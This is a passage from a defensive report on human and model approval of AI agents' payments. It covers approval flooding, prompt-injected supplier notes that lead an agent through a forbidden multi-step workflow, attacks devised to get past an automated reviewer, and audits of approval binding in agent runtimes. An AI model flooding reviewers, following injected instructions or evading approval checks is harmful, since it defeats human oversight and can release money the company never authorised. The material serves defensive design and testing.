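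Ordinary login approvals had this problem before agent approvals did. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes attackers who have a user's password and trigger hundreds of push notifications on the user's phone. The user may eventually accept one by accident or to make them stop. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that in Microsoft's studies, about 1% of users accepted a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, if 100 employees each received one request, there would be a 63% chance that at least one accepted.

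CISA's remedy is number matching, where the user must type a number from the login screen into their phone. A user who isn't logging in can't see the number, so an attacker gains little by sending more prompts. Number matching works less well for an agent's requests, because the agent may already be talking to Ben and could tell him the number.

Other CISA advice applies more directly. According to WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), a Western Australian government advisory, CISA recommends training users to report floods of prompts and investigating any prompts they refuse. A refused login prompt may mean somebody has stolen the password. If Ben refuses a payment that nobody at the company wanted, the company should find out why the agent requested it before the agent makes any more requests.

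### Limits on flooding

Flooding means sending so many approval requests that a reviewer eventually accepts a bad one. In the seven agent frameworks where Kodathala and colleagues could measure flood protection, they found no limit on requests within a run. In five, a single turn by the model created 20 pending approvals. Microsoft's ADR 0030 software accepted 50, because its design leaves rate limits to the program hosting the agent.

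Their own gateway, ASU, has four limits:

- Rate limit: each session can make at most six calls per minute.
- Cap on pending requests: a session can have one card waiting, and a user can have three across all sessions.
- Merging: identical retries appear as one card.
- Lockout: after three refusals, the requester can't ask again.

Merging identical requests doesn't combine a payment of 48,000 euros with one of 48,001, so a company should also group requests by supplier and invoice. A lockout should apply to the agent across sessions until a person has reviewed the refusals and lifted it. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* observed that agents usually look for another route after a refusal, so even an honest agent can trigger the lockout, which also delays its legitimate payments.

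In Kodathala and colleagues' tests with a simulated reviewer, flooding succeeded in every trial without limits and in 45% to 60% of trials with them. Each setting had only 20 trials, so the uncertainty is large. For ASU's default policy, the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 78%.

The success rate is still high because the limits reduce the number of attempts but not the chance of a mistake on each one. The researchers assumed, for instance, that their reviewer would miss a change in the first part of an email address 20% of the time. Three chances at 20% give 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, which is within the range they measured. For a reviewer who makes mistakes 2% of the time, three chances give about 6%. Limits therefore work well for Ben only if he reads each card carefully.

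Requesting approval less often can also help, but attacks can then succeed through actions that no longer need approval. In a separate simulation of tired reviewers, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when every action needed approval and 62% when none did. When only amounts and new payees needed approval, the rate was 31%, with 25 of those percentage points coming from actions that no longer needed it. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue. It is safest to remove requests for actions that can do little harm, such as reading an invoice, and keep them for actions such as changing a bank account.

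### One step of a harmful sequence

Suppose the purchasing agent reads an email on Monday and updates the supplier's bank account in the company's records. On Thursday it requests the payment of 48,000 euros. Ben's card shows the right supplier, the right amount and the account in the records, so nothing on it looks wrong. To catch the problem, he would need to know that the account came from an unverified email.

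*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorization failure. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then requests permission to send the report to the auditor, and the user has already allowed both the recipient and the tool.

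The researchers designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL), to show the connection. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action next to the relevant history. A short summary above the buttons combines them. In this case, the summary is that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and the agent would send it to the auditor. Trusted software records the events behind the summary, and the reviewer can open them. The screen leaves the reviewer to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

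The study compared the CCL with three other screens, using 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one screen, with 20 volunteers per screen. After two practice rounds, each decided on 12 requests, six harmful and six harmless, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or procurement, and had up to 12 steps.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
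|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The same, plus the action's exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| CCL, with the same facts as the full log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The full log contains the same facts as the CCL, so comparing the two tests whether the CCL's organisation also helps. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the CCL and 39 with the log. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in the CCL's favour, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The gain in comprehension, 5.1 points after adjustment, is also uncertain.

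The time saving is somewhat clearer, at about 5.4 seconds per decision compared with the log (95% interval 0.1 to 11.0). But the CCL still takes about twice as long as a short description, and participants rated it as considerably more work. If Ben answered 50 requests a day, he would spend about 28 minutes on them instead of 14 with the short description, and the extra effort could itself cause fatigue. A company should probably reserve such a screen for large or unusual payments.

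Refusing harmless requests matters more outside the study, where harmful requests are rare. Participants refused 17 of 120 harmless requests with the CCL, compared with 15 with the log and 10 with the short description. Suppose a company handles 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. At the study's rates, reviewers with the short description would approve five or six harmful requests and refuse about 830 harmless ones. Reviewers with the CCL would approve two or three harmful requests and refuse about 1,420 harmless ones.

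These figures probably overstate refusals, because half the requests in the study were harmful, which gave participants reason to be suspicious. Reviewers who rarely see a harmful request would refuse fewer harmless ones, but they would probably also miss more harmful ones. The researchers expect habit to become the main risk for such reviewers. They call their analysis exploratory because they didn't preregister it.

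The CCL showed no benefit for violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen. The supplier example may be one of these, because the email led to a change in the records, which determined the payment. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress such a chain too much and that a diagram or step-by-step explanation might work better.

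### Trusting the summary

Hossain and colleagues warn that a consequence summary is "a new point of trust". A wrong but confident summary could cause the automation bias it was meant to prevent. They therefore want every claim linked to evidence that the reviewer can open, and any gaps in the evidence marked. They haven't tested whether people notice a wrong summary, and they call that a necessary next study.

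A separate test of their software, without participants, gives some idea of how often the problem could arise. The software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported incomplete evidence for the other six. When the event records were incomplete, detection of cumulative violations fell from 86% to 64%. If the software missed a violation, Ben would see an accurate-looking card with nothing alarming on it.

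The same software was more effective when it blocked actions itself. With one agent, harmful runs that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and with another from 58 to 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The agents and attacks came from a benchmark, so a real company might see smaller gains.

Blocking also makes sense for payments when a company can write a clear rule. For example, the gateway could hold any payment to a bank account that changed in the past 30 days until someone phones the supplier on a known number. This rule would stop the 48,000-euro payment without relying on Ben to connect Thursday's request with Monday's email. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the software lacks evidence, with a clear statement of what is missing.

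### Language models as reviewers

A language model doesn't get tired, and some companies already let one decide whether an agent's action may proceed. How well it decides depends heavily on what it reads. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. Each model was given every request in three forms: the agent's own description, a trusted card with the agent's explanation, and a trusted card without it.

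| What the model read | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The trusted card with the explanation | 98% | 16% |

Every model refused more harmful requests with the card (90% to 100%) than with the description (13% to 52%). For the emailed report with the hidden blind copy, all 15 models approved the request when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card. Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed hardly any decisions.

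Most refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled some messages with placeholder text, which the card displayed but the description didn't mention. In 88 of 103 such refusals, the model gave the placeholder as its reason. Without those 88, the refusal rate for harmless requests falls to about 2%. Even if every refusal of a harmful request that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of harmful requests.

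The models did worst when a substituted value looked plausible, catching 88% of those requests even with the card. A wrong supplier account is likely to look plausible too, and a model can't tell from the card alone that it is wrong. The requests were few and handmade, so 98% is not an estimate for a company's real payments.

Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, devised attacks to get past it. Auto mode missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after improvements. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users choose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

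### Can a model's approval count as human sign-off?

If the company's policy requires a person to approve the payment, a model's approval shouldn't satisfy that policy. Microsoft's ADR 0030 takes this position. The policy may exist because a law or contract requires human approval, or because the company wants somebody who can answer for the decision, and a more accurate model meets neither need. Recording the model's answer as human approval would also make the log false.

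Wang and colleagues give two further reasons for keeping people involved. A model can lack information that the reviewer has, such as the fact that Ben's company is in a dispute with this supplier. And hidden instructions that manipulate the purchasing agent may also manipulate the model that checks it.

Recent evidence on the second risk is encouraging but limited. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to plant hidden instructions succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. But only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, so the test shows little about what the automated reviewer adds.

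Wang and colleagues also argued that people are indispensable, citing the fact that none of the 21 products they examined in April 2026 relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That argument became weaker in August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

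A company that trusts a model with some kinds of action can change its policy so that those actions no longer need human approval. It should record the decisions as automated approvals and limit how much money they can release. This is more honest than sending Ben hundreds of requests that he approves without reading, and it may be safer.

A model can screen payments that still need a person's approval. It reads the trusted card before or alongside Ben and can hold a payment or raise an objection, but it can't approve the payment for him. A mistaken or manipulated model could then delay a payment or miss a problem, but it couldn't release money by itself.

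The results from Anthropic's paid testers suggest how much each reviewer might contribute. The model missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Together they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the model alone and 143 for the testers alone, so nearly all the protection came from the model. Ben could add more than the testers did, because he knows the supplier and has a stake in the result, but only if he makes his own judgement.

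Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The gateway should therefore hide the model's assessment until Ben has answered, as with a second reviewer's decision. If he approves the payment but the model has flagged it, the gateway holds the payment and shows him the specific detail that was flagged.

False alarms could still make Ben ignore the filter. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, Ben will see about 20 false alarms for every real one. The actual false alarm rate may be lower, because the harmless requests in Kodathala and colleagues' test were designed to resemble harmful ones. The company can measure this by running the model on a few months of past payments before letting it interrupt anyone.

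## Keeping evidence and testing the validator

When the company learns that it paid 48,000 euros for goods that never arrived, someone has to find out who approved the payment, what they saw, and which checks the validator ran. A database row that reads "approved by Ben" records only a name, and anyone who can edit the database could have written it.

### What an approval record contains

A good record lets a stranger repeat every check without relying on Ben's memory.

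| Field | Entry for the supplier payment |
|---|---|
| Requester | The person whose instruction the agent acted on |
| Agent | The purchasing agent, its version and its session |
| Action | The full transfer in standard form, and its digest |
| Display | A copy of the card Ben saw |
| Reviewer | Ben's account and the key he used |
| Role | Finance manager, 50,000-euro limit, the supplier's running total |
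| Authentication | Passkey on an enrolled phone, with user verification |
| Reason | "Contract C-318, invoice 2026-1187, goods received 2 October" |
| Edits | None |
| Policy | The version of the rules that paused the payment |
| Times | When the system asked Ben, he signed, and the payment ran |
| Result | The outcome of each check, and the bank's confirmation |

The company has to save the role, the card and the policy version at the time of the decision, because all three change. A directory lookup next year would show Ben's new job, and newer software might display the card differently. In Schrock's draft on authorization receipts, the reviewer's signature also covers the exact policy version, so an approval given under one version can't be used for another.

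AWS recommends logging both when the system notified the reviewer and when they answered. The time between the two is the longest Ben can have spent on the request. The log should also include requests he rejected, requests that expired and responses the validator refused, because an investigator may need to see what somebody tried before they succeeded.

The validator's verdict and the bank's confirmation need separate entries. A receipt in Schrock's design shows that an executor used the approval, but it doesn't prove that the money moved.

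A record can also include the agent's account of why it asked for approval. Schrock's draft lets the agent choose one of six reasons, such as irreversibility, size or uncertainty, and add up to 280 characters. The reviewer's signature covers this text, but the text is still an unverified claim, and the draft bans policies from relaxing any check because of it.

Approval records last for years, and outsiders may read them. The company can replace a sensitive value, such as the account number, with a salted hash that the executor can recompute. It should also record codes rather than the agent's free text where possible, because the text may contain details of other work.

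### Hash-chained logs and shared keys

A hash-chained log makes later changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

Hₙ = SHA-256(canonical JSON of {previous: Hₙ₋₁, record: recordₙ})

If somebody changes the amount in entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Repairing entry 501 breaks entry 502, and so on to the end. An auditor who saved the latest hash yesterday can recompute the chain and find the change.

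Someone who controls the whole log can change entry 500 and recompute every hash after it, or delete the last few entries, and the chain will still be consistent. The company should therefore send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its auditor, at least once a day.

Kodathala and colleagues add a secret key to the chain in their gateway, ASU. Each entry has an HMAC, a short code computed from the entry and the key, so an agent that gets into the log can't rewrite it without the key. This works well inside the company, but it doesn't help the company prove to its bank that Ben approved the payment. Checking the code requires the same key that creates it, so the company could have computed the code itself, and the bank could too once it had the key.

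The researchers confirmed this in their formal model by replacing the passkey signature with a shared-key code. Each approval still covered one exact action, worked only once and was beyond the agent's reach, but it could no longer be proved to an outsider. Schrock's draft therefore bans shared-key codes from every step that an outsider has to verify.

### What a signed receipt proves

A receipt avoids this problem because Ben's private key stays on his phone and anyone can check the signature with his public key. ASU verified a receipt offline in a median of 144 microseconds.

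Schrock's receipt also proves that the log contained the approval. It uses a Merkle tree, which hashes the log's entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one root hash remains. To prove an entry is in the tree, the receipt needs about one extra hash per level, or at most 17 for the log of 90,210 entries in the draft's example. The log's operator signs the root, and the receipt includes the signed root, so the bank doesn't have to contact the log.

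A dishonest operator could still sign one root for the bank and another for the auditor. Schrock suggests having independent witnesses sign the roots or compare them. Witnesses run by the same company don't count as independent, since they could all be dishonest together.

The link between the key and Ben is often the weakest. Whoever controls the directory of reviewers' keys can enrol their own key under his name and then produce receipts that pass verification. The draft therefore requires the reviewer's organisation, not the firm that operates the approval service, to sign the directory. If that firm runs the directory anyway, a second party must sign each enrolment. This protects Ben's company from a dishonest supplier of approval software, but it protects the bank less, because the bank still has to take the company's word that the key belongs to Ben.

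An approval's date also needs outside evidence. Someone who takes over Ben's phone in November could sign an approval dated October. The latest revision of Schrock's draft acknowledges that a signer's own timestamp can't prove that the signature came before the theft. To confirm the October date, an auditor would need a root hash that covered the receipt and that an outsider saved that month.

Even a receipt with a trustworthy date proves only that a key signed an action. Schrock says it doesn't establish that the signer understood the action, or that the action was legal, safe or carried out. An optional extension adds evidence of the text prepared for the screen, but not of what the screen displayed or whether Ben read it. A receipt also still passes offline verification after the company has revoked his key, so an executor needs to check the key's current status before it pays.

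### The Internet-Drafts and 21 CFR Part 11

None of the 2026 drafts on this subject is a standard. The receipts draft describes the protocol of Schrock's employer, EMILIA Protocol. The draft's header marks it as intended for the standards track, but the IETF's tracker listed Schrock's August revision as an individual submission with no publication stream. Much of the testing is also in-house. Three of the programs that verify receipts come from one repository, and a fourth, written separately, passed an older set of 164 tests in July.

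Schrock's second draft addresses the smaller problem of binding human authorisation into other records. It names 11 agent-record formats and proposals that leave a place for human approval without defining what belongs there. Under the draft, a field that only asserts human approval does not count. The record must contain the signed evidence or its digest, and that evidence must concern the same action as the record. The verifier also has to report separately whether the signature is valid and whether it trusts the issuer.

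Under the same draft, an auditor who finds no approval can sign a statement saying so, listing the sources they searched and when, so others can check it.

In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) proposes that, before the agent starts, the user sign a time window and limits on what the agent may do. This resembles a standing grant, so the receipt alone wouldn't show that anyone looked at the 48,000 euros.

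Binding rules on electronic signatures are much older. The US Food and Drug Administration set out its requirements in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), usually called 21 CFR Part 11. They cover electronic records that the agency's regulations require, so they apply to a drug manufacturer's quality records but not to an ordinary supplier payment.

| | Schrock's receipts | Schrock's binding | Nelson's receipts | 21 CFR Part 11 |
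|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft, expires 17 February 2027 | Draft, expires 4 January 2027 | Draft, expires 15 December 2026 | US federal regulation |
| What the person signs | One exact action | Depends on the attached evidence | Limits and a time window | An electronic record |
| Name | An identifier linked to a key | A named person, if the evidence is embedded | The user's key | Printed name |
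| Time | Signing time and validity period | From the attached evidence | Permitted time window | Date and time of signing |
| Meaning | Approval or refusal | Approval or refusal | Delegation | Stated, such as review or approval |
| Link to the record | Signature covers the action's digest | Digest or embedded signature | Signed receipt in a log | Nobody can transfer the signature by ordinary means |

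Part 11 requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name and the meaning of the signature, so nobody can mistake a review for an approval. Schrock's receipts lack both, but a company using the receipts could add them to the displayed record. Part 11 also requires an audit trail in which changes don't obscure earlier entries, so a correction to Ben's reason should be a new entry. The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the records themselves.

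The regulation is less demanding about technology, since a user name and password can be enough. During one continuous session, each signature after the first needs only one of the two. This is risky if an agent shares the session, although Part 11 also requires that only the genuine owner use the signature. A password-based signature can satisfy Part 11 without giving the bank anything it can verify for itself.

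### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Many developers rely on the approval step in their agent runtime, the software that runs the agent, instead of building a gateway. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published an audit of ten runtimes. They wrote a test program for each and ran nine in separate environments, replacing the language model with a stub so that the model couldn't affect the results. They assessed the tenth, OpenClaw, from its released code, because its approval loop needs a real model.

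To test binding, the researchers tried to change an action after its approval, both as someone who could resume the paused run and as someone who could write to its saved state. A runtime passed if it prevented the change in both cases, and got a partial result if it prevented it only in the first case. To test single use, they submitted an approval a second time, submitted it again after restoring an earlier state, and tried it on a different call.

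CrewAI and AutoGen each have two approval mechanisms, which makes 12 rows.

| Runtime and version | Bound to the action | Single use | Limits repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Yes | Partly | No |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | No | Partly | No |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partly | Partly | No |
| Agno 3.1.3 | No | Partly | No |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | No | Partly | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, human input | Not applicable | Not applicable | No (judged, not tested) |
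| CrewAI 1.15.27, approval gate | No (low severity) | Yes | Not tested |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5, human input | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5, approval gate | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| smolagents 1.26.0 | No approval step | No approval step | No approval step |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| OpenClaw 2026.10.3 | Partly (code review) | Partly (code review) | Partly (code review) |

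Of the eight rows where the researchers could measure binding, three passed, one partly passed and four failed. OpenAI's software ties each call to one set of values and rejects a resumed run whose values differ. Google's software rejected all five mismatched confirmations, but someone who can write to its session store can still change the values. Pydantic AI runs whatever is in the message history it receives, and in CrewAI later code can alter values that earlier code approved.

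In five rows of the single-use results, an approval triggered its action once in normal use but twice after the researchers restored an earlier state, because approvals in these runtimes have no nonce or expiry of their own. An agent could therefore pay the supplier again after a routine crash recovery.

None of the seven measurable rows limited repeated requests. The runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags, so none produced an approval record that a third party could verify. The finding about approval records comes from reading the runtimes' interfaces, not from an experiment.

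The counts leave out 32 results that rest on the researchers' reading of code or documentation. They also leave out whether the agent can reach the approval step, since the researchers treat any approval code that runs inside the agent's own process as reachable. The researchers wrote manual tests for three proprietary products, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, but didn't run them, so the results don't include these products. The results cover only each runtime's documented approval step, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps with extra code.

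They also apply only to the versions in the table, and later releases may differ. Agno shows why a company should test for fixes itself. Arun Kumar had earlier reported that versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9 allowed an action to be changed after approval. Kodathala and colleagues repeated the test on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, and the changed action ran on all three. Version 3.1.3 did stop a simple repeat from running the action a second time, but not a repeat after restoring an earlier state. The researchers have published their test programs, so a company can run them against its installed version.

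### An acceptance test for the 48,000-euro request

A company can test its validator on a copy of the system connected to a fake bank. In the test below, every response comes from the named person's enrolled phone, arrives on time and includes a reason, unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Response | Expected verdict | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Ben approves | Accept | All checks pass |
| "Approve" arrives in the agent's chat under Ben's name | Reject | Passkey signature |
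| Ana approves | Reject | Reviewer's limit |
| Chloe approves after telling the agent to make the payment | Reject | Separation of duties |
| Ben's approval expires before the payment runs | Reject | Expiry |
| Somebody presents Ben's approval again after the payment | Reject | Single use |
| The amount changes to 48,001 euros after Ben approves | Reject | Action digest |
| Ben loses his finance role before the payment runs | Reject | Authority at execution |
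| Ben approves the same payment on the company's test system | Reject | System named in the approval |
| Ben approves without a reason | Hold | Required reason |
| Ben approves, but the validator can't reach the directory | Hold | Current role |
| Ben cuts the amount to 40,000 euros and signs the new card | Accept for 40,000 only | Edit rules and new digest |

"Hold" means the payment waits for missing information. Schrock's draft similarly separates a refusal from an indeterminate result, where the verifier couldn't complete a check. An indeterminate result must not lead to payment or a blind retry.

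The two rows that end in "accept" matter because a validator that blocks everything would pass the other ten. Schrock includes a similar case for quorums. If the policy requires two approvals from three eligible reviewers, the test sends exactly two, to catch software that has started to require all three.

Each row breaks only one rule, so the tester can see which check is missing. The tester should confirm the verdict, the logged reason and the fake bank's records. If the validator rejects Ana because her session expired, the test hasn't shown that it checks her limit. Kodathala and colleagues likewise took their results from a mock ledger rather than the agent's own report.

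The company should run the tests in the table on every route that can approve or execute a payment, and run them again after each upgrade. It should also repeat the single-use test after restoring the agent from a backup.

Tests should also send the same valid approval many times at once and check that the bank receives only one payment. Timing faults appear only occasionally, so this check needs many runs. If a fault causes a double payment in 1% of runs, 20 runs have an 82% chance of missing it (0.99²⁰), while 300 runs have about a 5% chance.

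Two more test cases come from Schrock's draft. A message might contain the amount field twice with different values. One program could read the first value for the card and another could pay the second, so the validator must reject the message. If the company requires two reviewers, the test should also combine one signature from each of two separate requests for the same payment. The validator should reject the combination because the reviewers did not take part in the same approval.

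### Signs to monitor

The most useful routine check compares the bank's statement with the approval records. The policy requires approval for every payment of this size, so a payment without a valid record suggests that somebody bypassed the validator. The comparison works even if the validator is broken, because the bank's statement doesn't depend on the validator.

Other signs should alert someone the same day:

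- The validator refuses a reused approval or one whose digest doesn't match.
- A new key approves a large payment soon after its enrolment.
- A payment runs under a policy version that nobody remembers introducing.
- Ben reports a request that he didn't expect, or an approval that he didn't give.

Approvals that take two or three seconds are another clear warning, because nobody can check a supplier's account number that fast. Refusal rates are harder to interpret. If one payment in 1,000 is bad and Ben reviews 200 a year, he has an 82% chance of refusing none all year even if he makes no mistakes.

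A drill gives better evidence. With the reviewers' agreement, the company occasionally sends a request whose card contains a wrong detail and counts how many reviewers notice. The executor must be unable to run these requests. Twelve drills are enough to reveal a reviewer who approves everything, but too few to confirm that a reviewer is careful. If Ben catches all 12 drills in a year, his true miss rate could still be as high as about 22%, using a one-sided 95% limit.

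### After a suspected false approval

If Ben sees the 48,000-euro payment in a monthly report and says he never approved it, the company should at first assume he is right.

1. Stop. Ask the bank to recall the payment, suspend the agent, and block the executor from running anything that depends on Ben's key or the same approval page.

2. Save the evidence. Copy the logs, the card, the approval page's code and the agent's saved state before anyone repairs or restarts them. Get the last root hash that an outsider holds.

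3. Revoke. Disable Ben's key, end his sessions, and cancel his pending requests, unused approvals and standing grants. Cancel any tokens that work outside the company's own validator as well. Part 11 has a similar rule for lost or stolen devices that generate passwords, and requires urgent reports of attempted misuse.

4. Find the check that failed. If the signature doesn't match any enrolled key, the validator is faulty. If it matches a key that Ben never enrolled, the fault is in enrolment. If the signature is his but the digest belongs to another payment, binding failed. If everything matches, somebody may have used his phone, the page may have shown him a different payment, or he may have approved it and forgotten. The receipt can't distinguish between these last three, but the copied page and the phone itself may.

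5. Find the affected actions. The search depends on the cause. For a stolen phone, it covers everything the key signed since Ben last certainly had it. For a false enrolment, it covers everything the key ever signed. An altered page affects every reviewer who used it, and a faulty validator affects every payment since the faulty version went live. The investigators shouldn't rely on the dates inside the receipts, because a thief could have chosen them.

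6. Re-enrol. Ben gets a new key on a clean device, after a colleague has verified him in person. He or Chloe then reviews any cancelled payments and grants that the company still wants. Old receipts remain useful as evidence of past decisions, but they can't authorise anything new.

7. Repeat the acceptance test, with this failure added as another row, before the agent can request payments again.
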